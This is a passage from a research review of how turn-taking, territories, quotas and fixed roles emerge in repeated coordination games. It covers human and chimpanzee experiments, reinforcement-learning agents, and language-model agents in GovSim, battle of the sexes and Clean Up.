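*The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016) describes a couple who have split up and want to avoid each other on their coffee breaks, in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. In one version of the paper's experiment, the better choice was worth 4 cents and the other 1 cent, and players who made the same choice got nothing.

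| | B goes for the better prize | B goes for the poorer prize |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes for the better prize** | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| **A goes for the poorer prize** | 1 and 4 | 0 and 0 |

As with the two fishing spots, the single round has two orderly equilibria and a random one. In the random one, each player goes for the better prize four times out of five, and they collide in 68 per cent of rounds. Over 50 rounds, the players can expect these totals:

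| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always gets the better prize | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| They alternate | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Random equilibrium | 40 | 40 | 80 |

B has a reason to accept the poor role, because it pays more than the random equilibrium. But B might earn even more by going for the better prize every round until A agrees to alternate. Each collision costs B only 1 cent, and alternation would bring B an extra 1.5 cents a round on average, so B would come out ahead if A gave in before round 30. In the other version of the experiment, the prizes were worth 2 cents and 1 cent and the game lasted 60 rounds, so B would come out ahead only if A gave in before round 20.

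Hawkins and Goldstone recruited participants online and analysed 223 pairs. Each player steered a figure towards one of two targets, and the computer randomly chose which target held the better prize each round. Some pairs played in real time and could change course at any moment. In the other pairs, both players committed to a target simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice.

Fairness in the table is the number of times the less successful player won the better prize, divided by the number of times the more successful player won it. The last column measures how hard it is to predict a pair's next actions from its earlier ones, so a lower figure means a more stable pattern.

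| | Rounds without a collision | Fairness | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time, 4 and 1 cents | 84% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Real time, 2 and 1 cents | 84% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Simultaneous, 4 and 1 cents | 69% | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Simultaneous, 2 and 1 cents | 70% | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Under the random equilibrium, pairs would avoid collisions in only 32 per cent of rounds with the larger prize and 44 per cent with the smaller one. Even the pairs that chose simultaneously coordinated much better than this. Playing in real time helped further because one player could see a collision coming and turn away.

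With the larger prize, real-time players held their course longer in the early rounds before one gave way, as the holding-out calculation suggests. After about a fifth of the game, they were giving way sooner than players competing for the smaller prize. Hawkins and Goldstone argue that costly early conflict pushed these pairs to settle on a convention, while pairs with less at stake could keep resolving each round separately.

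Pairs could also share fairly without alternating. If one player always went to the top target and the other to the bottom one, each would get the better prize about half the time by chance. This is close to a territorial solution, and some pairs found it without talking. It was more common among pairs that chose simultaneously, possibly because players who keep to one side don't need to remember who won last, so a collision doesn't leave them unsure whose turn it is.

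### Equal winnings without turns

Equal winnings do not prove that players took turns. In each of these invented sequences of winners, A and B win five times each.

| Winners | Times the winner changed, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B A B | 9 |
| A B B A B A A A B B | 5 |
| A A A A A B B B B B | 1 |

If a coin toss decided each round, the winner would change 4.5 times on average in ten rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, coin tosses would give a fairness score of about 0.95.

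By the same calculation, pairs in Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment would have had a fairness score of about 0.8 if they had tossed a coin for the better prize in each round they finished without a collision. The average score was lower in all four conditions, so winnings were more unequal than coin tosses would have made them. Some pairs shared the better prize evenly, but in others one player must have won it far more often.

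Papadopoulos and colleagues criticise earlier studies of this game, including Hawkins and Goldstone's, for not consistently comparing players with a random baseline. Their standard is *perfect alternation*, in which each of n agents wins alone exactly once in every n rounds, always in the same order. They convert scores on their alternation measures into the share of a group that would have to alternate perfectly to produce the same score. For ten trained agents, that share was about a fifth.

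In pairs, agents without memory of earlier rounds scored 20 per cent below random players on the measure that counts only wins by a single agent. They fell further behind as groups grew. Memory did not consistently make turn-taking easier, since agents with memory did worst in groups of five, where they scored 76 per cent below random players.

The agents still fell short of random play at every group size when Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with a rule that divided the prize among those who reached it. This weakens the possible objection that the original game discouraged turns by giving agents a fixed small share each when several, but not all, reached the prize together.

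The failure of these Q-learning agents doesn't mean that the Clean Up agents could not rotate, because the Clean Up agents used a different learning method and had a reward for keeping up with the group's cleaning.

### Turns with and without talking

*Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games* (Sibly, Tisdell and Evans, 2015) tested whether people would take turns even when each could gain by refusing. Pairs of students played one of three games for 30 rounds. In every round, each player either insisted on the larger prize or gave way. For each game, 16 pairs played without communicating and another 16 could chat.

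| | Both insist | One insists, one gives way | Pairs taking turns, no chat | Pairs taking turns, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 0 each | 20 and 10 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Low conflict | 11 each | 20 and 10 | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| High conflict | 11 each | 29 and 1 | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

If both gave way, neither got anything. Alternation brings each player 15 a round on average in all three games.

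In a single round of either conflict game, insisting earns a player more whatever the other player does. Players who care only about their own earnings should both insist in round 30. Since nothing they do in round 29 can change that, they should insist then too, and so on back to the first round. Each would earn 330, compared with 450 from taking turns.

Most pairs took turns anyway. In the conflict games, some pairs stopped at the end, when the player due to give way had nothing left to gain. Nine of the 20 pairs that had taken turns without chat continued through the last round, compared with 23 of the 32 that had done so with chat. Sibly and colleagues suggest that some people value cooperation itself, while others cooperate only as long as they benefit.

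In all but one of the pairs without chat that ended up with both players insisting, one player had tried early on to start alternating, but the other did not follow.

Practice with new partners did little to increase turn-taking. In another version of the experiment, 32 students who could not chat played the high-conflict game with five partners in succession, for 14 rounds per partner. Nine of the 16 pairs took turns in the first match and ten in the last. Six students never took turns with any partner. In a separate group of 32 students who could chat, every pair took turns in every match.

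Students in the token game also coordinated much better once they could talk, but they often used chat to divide the field or agree when to start. The contest had no field to divide, so the success of turn-taking there doesn't mean that people who can talk generally prefer taking turns to dividing territory.

### Who does the chore

In a *volunteer's dilemma*, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member volunteers, but volunteering has a cost, so each would rather somebody else did it. In *Take One for the Team!* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), small groups played this game repeatedly. Players took turns when their costs were equal, but when costs differed, the players with the lowest cost did most of the volunteering.

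Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet (2021), in *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma*, repeated the comparison with 64 groups of three. In each of 48 rounds, each player received 80 cents if anyone volunteered and nothing if nobody did. Volunteering cost 50 cents, but in half of the groups one player paid only 30. The players could not talk, but after each round they saw what everyone had done.

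The table shows earnings in cents over three rounds.

| | A | B and C, each | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, A always volunteers | 90 | 240 | 570 |
| Equal costs, all take turns | 190 | 190 | 570 |
| A pays less, A always volunteers | 150 | 240 | 630 |
| A pays less, all take turns | 210 | 190 | 590 |

When costs are equal, having the same player volunteer every time is less fair than taking turns and saves no money. When player A's cost is lower, the group earns the most by leaving the work to A. Compared with taking turns, this saves the group 40 cents every three rounds, but A earns 60 cents less.

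Przepiorka and colleagues measured the share of rounds that belonged to an unbroken pattern of at least three rounds. With equal costs, all three players took turns volunteering in 34 per cent of rounds, and the same player volunteered alone in 6 per cent. If each player had volunteered at random a third of the time, fewer than 6 per cent of rounds would have fallen into such a rotation. When volunteering cost player A less, A was the regular volunteer in 30 per cent of rounds, and rotation fell to 7 per cent. In both conditions, more than half of the rounds fitted none of these patterns.

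Concern for other people did not explain why groups took turns. Each participant got a score for how much they cared about others' earnings, based on how they divided money between themselves and a stranger before the game. When costs were equal, groups with higher scores took turns less, apparently because more than one person often volunteered in the same round. But the effect on turn-taking was not significant in a second experiment, so this result may not be reliable.

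#### A player who stands out

A player with a lower cost of volunteering also stands out, and players might choose A for that reason rather than to save money. The second experiment tested this with 80 new groups. In some, one player had a pink field on the screen while the others had blue ones, but volunteering cost all three the same. In others, volunteering cost one player more, at 60 cents. The distinctive role either stayed with one player or went to a randomly chosen player each round.

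| Distinctive player | Role | That player always volunteers | All three take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Fixed (first experiment) | 30% | 7% |
| Lower cost | Redrawn each round | 54% | 1% |
| Different colour | Fixed | 0% | 42% |
| Different colour | Redrawn each round | 18% | 25% |
| Higher cost | Fixed | 1% | 32% |
| Higher cost | Redrawn each round | 2% | 27% |

Standing out was not enough to make someone the regular volunteer. When one player had a higher cost, groups also usually rotated among all three, although the other two could have saved the group money by alternating between themselves. This would have saved only 10 cents every three rounds, a quarter of what groups saved when they left the work to a player with a lower cost.

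Groups followed a convention most often when the low cost moved randomly from player to player. Leaving the work to whoever had the low cost then saved money and spread the burden fairly over time. Similarly, drawing lots at Alanya gave every boat the same chance of a good starting spot.

The redrawn colour could have done this too, since it showed everyone who should volunteer and marked each player equally often. Groups rarely used it. A shared signal had often helped agents in the simulated fishery, but these players had only 54 rounds, and Przepiorka and colleagues suspect the random changes confused them.

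### Learning rules that reproduce these habits

Nunner, Przepiorka and Janssen, in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* (2022), asked whether simple learning programs would develop the same conventions as people. They compared the behavior of three kinds of Q-learning agent with the results of Diekmann and Przepiorka's experiment. In the groups with unequal costs, volunteering cost one player 10 cents and each of the others 50.

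- **ClassicQ** remembered its own choices in the last two rounds and decided whether to volunteer in the next one.
- **SequenceX** chose a plan for the next three rounds, such as "rest, rest, volunteer", and carried it out before choosing again. It had eight possible plans.
- **VolunteerX** chose whether to volunteer immediately, after one round of rest or after two. It could also rest for one round and then choose again.

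The agents did not see who else had volunteered and could learn about the others only through their own rewards. Nunner and colleagues tried 484 combinations of settings for each kind of agent, with both selfish and group-minded versions. The table shows how far the best version of each kind was from the human results, in percentage points. This error combines the rates of solitary volunteering, turn-taking between two players and turn-taking among all three.

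| | Error with unequal costs | Error with equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| ClassicQ | 3.9 | 26.4 |
| SequenceX | 25.0 | 6.8 |
| VolunteerX | 13.5 | 5.1 |

ClassicQ reproduced the pattern of a low-cost player regularly volunteering, while the two planners reproduced turn-taking. No single model closely matched both patterns. The best compromise, a version of VolunteerX, was off by about 16 points with unequal costs and 17 with equal costs.

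ClassicQ agents remembered enough to take turns, so limited memory does not explain their failure. An agent can volunteer after resting for two rounds and rest if it volunteered in either of the last two. Three agents following this rule will rotate forever if they start at different points in the cycle. Some ClassicQ agents learned the rule, but usually not all three in a group.

Planning may help because the agent tries out and repeats a whole cycle as a unit. If three SequenceX agents each pick a plan at random, the plans form a perfect rotation about once in 85 times. The agents can then learn that these plans produce high rewards together. An agent that chooses one round at a time has to learn separately when to volunteer and when to rest, while the other agents keep changing their behavior too.

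This supports the broader idea that how agents explore affects which arrangement they find. But the programmers gave the agents plans up to three rounds long, the length of a rotation among three players. The models can show how a group settles into a rotation once its members can consider one, but not how anyone comes up with the idea.

They also learned more slowly than people. Turn-taking sometimes took up to 100 rounds to stabilise, while the human experiment lasted only 48 to 56. People had an advantage because they could see who had volunteered and work out whose turn might come next.

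### Children and chimpanzees

Animals that compete repeatedly could also take turns or let one individual dominate. Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011), in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, simulated groups of ten animals that fought over food or other prizes. Some individuals became less willing to fight an opponent after beating it and more willing after losing to it, so they took turns. Others reacted the opposite way, and one of each pair became permanently dominant.

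Turn-taking and dominance could both evolve when prizes were small, but only dominance evolved when they were large. Turn-takers did well with one another because they rarely fought, but they lost out to more persistent fighters. Whichever habit was already common therefore tended to stay common. Franz and colleagues knew of no test of whether real animals share low-value resources by taking turns.

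Knofe, Engelmann and colleagues (2019), in *Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem*, gave each member of a pair a tool and joined the two tools with a rope too short for both to be used at once. Chimpanzees needed a stick to get yoghurt from a box, and five-year-old children needed to dip a stamp in ink to fill in a sheet with eight circles. The researchers formed 18 pairs from 12 chimpanzees. Three pairs stopped using the apparatus, and the other 15 each had ten trials of ten minutes. Of the 40 pairs of children, three dropped out, and the rest each had five trials of up to two and a half minutes.

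In a typical pair of chimpanzees, one used the tool about 76 per cent of the time. The children shared it about equally and passed it back and forth much more often. Some children dominated a single trial, but the imbalance mostly disappeared over the five trials.

The frequent exchanges show that many children took turns within a trial. The equal totals are weaker evidence of this, because two children who both completed their sheets would each have stamped eight times even if one had finished before the other began.

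Chimpanzees did not always monopolise the tool either. In five of the 15 pairs, the more frequent user accounted for at most 60 per cent of uses, and in one pair both used it equally often. The three pairs with the most equal use were all friends.

The children came mainly from middle-class families in one German city, and all the chimpanzees belonged to one group, so the study cannot show that children everywhere take turns, or that the difference between the species comes from evolution rather than upbringing. Knofe and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which children kept cooperating by alternating who got the reward, but only from about age five. Children may learn the habit, or may need skills that develop by that age.

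#### A lid that needs holding up

Sutherland, Haun and Sánchez-Amaro (2026), in *Chimpanzee groups achieve sustainable resource use in a common-pool resource dilemma*, tested larger groups. Fifteen chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo took part in 17 different pairs and seven groups of four. They could eat from a pool of yoghurt only by dipping in a stick, but the sticks, one per chimpanzee, also held up the lid. If they removed all the sticks, the lid closed within ten seconds and ended the meal unless one of them put a stick back in time.

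This is similar to a volunteer's dilemma, because one chimpanzee has to leave its stick in place so that the others can eat. Three can eat at once in a group of four, but only one can in a pair. The chimpanzees could have taken turns going without food or shared their sticks, but they did neither.

Groups of four kept the lid open for an average of 168 seconds, compared with 70 for pairs. Some of this difference probably comes from the number of sticks. If every chimpanzee took its stick at a random moment, the last of four sticks would be removed about 39 per cent later than the last of two. A comparison with a control without a lid gives better evidence of restraint. Groups of four removed their last stick after 82 seconds in the control and after 165 when doing so would close the lid. Pairs waited only slightly longer with the lid, 56 seconds instead of 44, and this difference could be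 due to chance.

Groups of four also lasted longer when the dominant chimpanzee used the sticks for a smaller share of the time, so they did not succeed simply because one strong individual kept the others away. Sutherland and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with pairs, in which the most successful chimpanzees divided the food very unequally. About 40 per cent of pairs of German six-year-olds solved a similar problem, and the children who did best talked, made rules and shared more evenly.

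### Habits that people bring to a new game

These experiments make it more likely that people came to Clean Up already familiar with taking turns. Many five-year-olds in Germany took turns with a tool they had just learned to use, and adults tried to start alternating even with partners who refused. Sibly and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Cason, Lau and Mui in which people who had taken turns before were more likely to do so again and to teach it to newcomers.

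People who are familiar with taking turns still have to work out who goes first. In the volunteer's dilemma with equal costs, Przepiorka and colleagues estimate that a fairly self-interested group took turns about 14 per cent of the time in round 5 and 42 per cent in round 45. People seem to have known about taking turns from the start but needed practice to coordinate.

Some people in these experiments kept to one side of the screen instead, or left the chore to whoever could do it most easily. People might have adopted fixed roles in Clean Up too if one player had been much faster at cleaning, or if chance had regularly evened out the burden.

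## Language-model agents

Language-model agents, like people, start a new game with some idea of how to share, because the human text they learn from contains many examples of rotas, quotas and property lines. Most of them also adapt by reading the record of the game so far, rather than by taking millions of partly random steps. If territories were rare in Clean Up only because agents that move randomly drift, language-model agents should form territories more easily. In the experiments so far, they have settled on quotas or fixed roles more often than on turns.

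### A partner that alternates

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten rounds of battle of the sexes. If both players chose the same option, the one who favoured it got 10 points and the other got 7, but if they chose differently, neither got any. The models read the rules and the results of earlier rounds as text and could not talk to their partner.

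One partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, chose its own favourite in every round, so it matched its partner half the time and earned 50 points. Alternating too would have earned it 85. GPT-4 behaved the same way with new labels, new cover stories and different payoffs.

When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 did so correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it read the same game as an onlooker. When the researchers then had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in round 5, matched its partner in 80 per cent of rounds and earned 71 points.

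It would be easy to conclude that prediction teaches a model to take turns, but the results against other partners suggest otherwise.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds that matched | Player 1 chose its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Alternating program | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4, predicting | Alternating program | 80% | 70% |
| Alternating program | GPT-4, predicting | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 60% | 40% |
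| GPT-4 | GPT-4, predicting | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4, predicting | GPT-4, predicting | 100% | 100% |

Two copies of GPT-4 that predicted each other's choices matched in every round, but always on player 1's favourite. Over ten rounds, that gives player 1 100 points and player 2 70. So prediction helped GPT-4 fit in with whatever its partner was doing, which led to turn-taking only if the partner was already alternating. Even then, the result depended on which player GPT-4 was, since as player 2 it matched the alternating program in only 30 per cent of rounds.

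The researchers also had 195 people play against one version or the other. People matched the predicting version more often and scored about 0.7 points more per round with it. These results also measure matching, and a pair could match every time without ever taking turns.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this result as its example of a model that fails to take turns. *FAIRGAME* (2025) used the same kind of game and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end, while GPT-4o reached a moderate level and Llama 3.1 405B stayed largely uncoordinated. Its coordination score has the same limitation, because it counts a pair as perfectly coordinated even if they always pick the same player's favourite.

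### Sharing by quota

When language-model agents can talk about a shared resource, they tend to agree on how much each may take rather than divide territory or take turns.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. As in *Kant-Q*, the fish left in the lake double each month, up to 100 tons. The agents choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. The pasture and the river follow the same arithmetic.

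The researchers tested 15 models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, and most models never did. Those scores are out of date, but the agents' conversations are still informative. In most of them, the agents settled on a limit for each agent's harvest, at or below what the stock could replace. Among the four models that did best, agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more than agents that could.

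Quotas work well for this lake. Every month, each agent can take 10 tons from a full lake, as the agents in *Kant-Q* learned to do, or one agent can take 50 tons while the others wait. Both plans yield 600 tons a year.

| Plan | Each agent's catch after 12 months |
|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 tons a month | 120 tons |
| One agent at a time takes 50 tons | 150 tons for two agents, 100 tons for three |

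The quota is fairer over 12 months because 12 turns don't divide evenly among five agents. It also means the agents don't have to decide who goes first. The game has no map to divide and no fishing spot with room for only one boat, so nothing in it gives rotation an advantage. The setting probably encourages equal quotas too, since GovSim gives every agent the same role and the same right to harvest, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out.

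A quota can be vulnerable to newcomers. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish a norm for three months, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the harvest was divided less equally. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a lot at first and cut back after the others discussed it.

Agents do not split resources equally by default, though. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated over resources for projects with different needs. Both agents asked for the same amount of a resource in only 12.5 per cent of rounds (15.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 12.7 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 10.7 per cent for GPT-5 Mini). In almost half of these rounds, the pair did worse than it could have.

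Later versions of GovSim mostly score survival, total harvest and inequality. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for instance, five recent models reached efficiencies of 39 to 62 per cent in one of the games. These scores can't distinguish a quota from a rotation, because both can preserve the stock and give everyone a similar total harvest.

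### Agents that think alike

Copies of one model see the same scene and reason about it in the same way, so without conversation they go for the same thing. People rarely have this problem to the same degree.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call the symmetry trap. In their main test, two agents had ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls, areas to survey or rooms to search. In the competitive version, if both chose the same target, neither got it. With randomness turned off, pairs playing the ball version never finished, even when one agent was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower", because both went for the same ball and then corrected themselves in the same way.

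Randomness helps only a little. If two agents choose independently from the same probabilities over eight targets, they collide at least one time in eight. To finish in four steps they must avoid a collision with eight targets left, then six, four and two. The best possible chance is

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27

Asking an agent to predict its partner helped GPT-4 when the partner alternated, but it is less useful when the partner is a copy of the agent. In the competitive version, the predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time. Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work out from the scene whether the team should converge on a target, divide the targets or complete stages in order, and then take the role its label implied. The table compares the three approaches, all with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The last column shows results for five agents playing GovSim without talking.

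| Instructions to the agents | Divided all eight targets in time | Share of GovSim's 12 rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then act | 41% | 27% |
| Predict the others first | 73% | 32% |
| Work out a division from the scene | 99% | 85% |

(The GovSim figures are not comparable with GPT-4o's 53 per cent, which is the share of runs that lasted to the end.)

In GovSim, agents that predicted the others would harvest took this as a reason to harvest first. The third approach worked much better, but the researchers had given the agents the idea of dividing things up by label. Like the clock in the simulated fishery, labels coordinate agents only if the agents read them the same way. In the target game, the agents did divide a set of places, at least for one short episode. The GovSim results cover only survival and total harvest, so they do not show whether the agents took turns resting.

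### Fixed cleaners in Clean Up

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, put seven small language models into Clean Up for episodes of 150 steps. The untrained models performed very poorly. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters fired the cleaning beam on 96 per cent of its moves but never turned to face the dirt, so no agent ate an apple.

The researchers then replaced single steps with a menu of short errands, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt. The menu had no option for sending messages. The researchers trained the agents by reinforcement learning, giving each its own small set of adjustable weights on top of a shared model. After training, teams averaged 60 to 106 apples, depending on the model.

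In the run that the researchers examined, the agents did not take turns. Three ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. Maps of each agent's movements show the eaters in the orchard and the cleaners along the river, but they don't establish whether the cleaners divided the river among themselves. This run may not be typical, because the three eaters' total of about 175 apples is far above the average for any of the models.

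Fixed roles are unsurprising here because the agents shared the team's reward, as did the agents in Radke and colleagues' teams. The episodes were also less than a sixth as long as those in Hughes and colleagues' training, which left little time to rotate roles.

The menu of errands matters for the argument about random exploration because an agent that picks an errand at random goes to one place and does something useful there, whereas a random step leads nowhere in particular. Agents trained on single steps never earned an apple. Agents that chose among errands found a stable division of labour, though those that all shared one set of adjustable weights did not. How easily a group finds an arrangement therefore depends on whether its members try single steps or longer plans, much as it did for the simulated volunteers that chose plans three rounds long.

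Mao and Perrault also trained seven agents on a version of the apple game with six patches, where an emptied patch never recovers. Untrained agents using the menu had stripped all six by about step 200. After training, about two agents harvested while the others waited, and an average of 2.5 patches survived to step 400. This could be turn-taking if the agents swapped roles, but they report only how many waited, not whether the same ones always did, which is possible since the reward was shared and an agent could wait forever without losing any.

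A fairer test of turn-taking would reward each agent only for what it eats. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) has a Clean Up task with this rule, in which agents must also discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. On each move, an agent must declare whether it is crafting a tool, cleaning, harvesting or exploring. Researchers could use those declarations to record who cleans when and compare that order with a shuffled one. For repeated contests, *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a volunteer's dilemma with five players and ten rounds, and tracks how often players volunteer and whether they specialise. In each round, every player gets 8 points if anyone volunteers, and each volunteer loses 3. A perfect rotation would give everyone 74 points in total, while a single permanent volunteer would get 50 and the rest 80.

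### Programs written with turns in them

Language models can also write the rules that agents follow. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), one model wrote a program that controlled all ten players in Clean Up, while Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a researcher, kept revising the instructions, feedback and tools given to the first model. The players did not need to communicate because they all ran the same program, which had access to the whole map.

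The goal was to get the highest total reward in four of the eight runs and to raise the reward of the worst-off player in the other four. In this version, a player loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam. The table shows averages over two runs.

| Model that wrote the program | Goal | Group's points per step | Equality | Worst-off player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Highest total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
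| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Help the worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Highest total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Help the worst-off | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the goal was the highest total, the AI researcher wrote instructions for fixed roles, and some players cleaned for the whole episode. When the goal was to help the worst-off, it wrote instructions for a timed rotation in three runs out of four. In the fourth, all the players switched together between cleaning and harvesting, depending on how dirty the river was, rather like the students who agreed to wait together in the token game.

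The rotation depended on the sum of a player's number and the count of time periods so far. For example, each period might last 100 steps, and a player might clean whenever the sum ends in 0, 1 or 2.

| Steps | Players who clean |
|---|---|
| 0–99 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| 100–199 | 9, 0 and 1 |
| 200–299 | 8, 9 and 0 |

After 1,000 steps, every player has cleaned for 300 of them. The rule needs a shared clock and a different number for each player, and the program had both.

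With Gemini, taking turns reduced the group's total by only about 1 per cent. The AI researcher also divided the map into zones or lanes in seven of the eight runs, including all four that aimed to help the worst-off. It therefore combined territories with turns, as the fishermen at Alanya did.

Gallego notes that a single program controls every player, so none can refuse its turn, and the task is closer to drawing up a schedule than to resolving a dilemma. These arrangements are therefore not conventions. But the runs show that a language model can propose both zones and rotations without first finding them through random movement. Whether it proposed a rotation depended on the goal. This suggests that, at least for a planner, fairness explains turn-taking better than ease of discovery does.

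In Gathering, a game where four players collect apples and nobody has to do a chore, the programs divided only space. The AI researcher assigned each player the apples that player could reach first, and equality averaged at least 0.96 even though the only goal was the highest total. Gallego (2026) found similar territories with ten players in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, an earlier paper that did not use the AI researcher. In that paper, models that saw only the average reward sometimes wrote elaborate combat routines, while those that also saw scores for equality and peace wrote programs that divided the territory and never attacked. Because the apples reappear every 25 steps however many the players take, these territories reduce walking and fighting but are not needed to prevent overharvesting.
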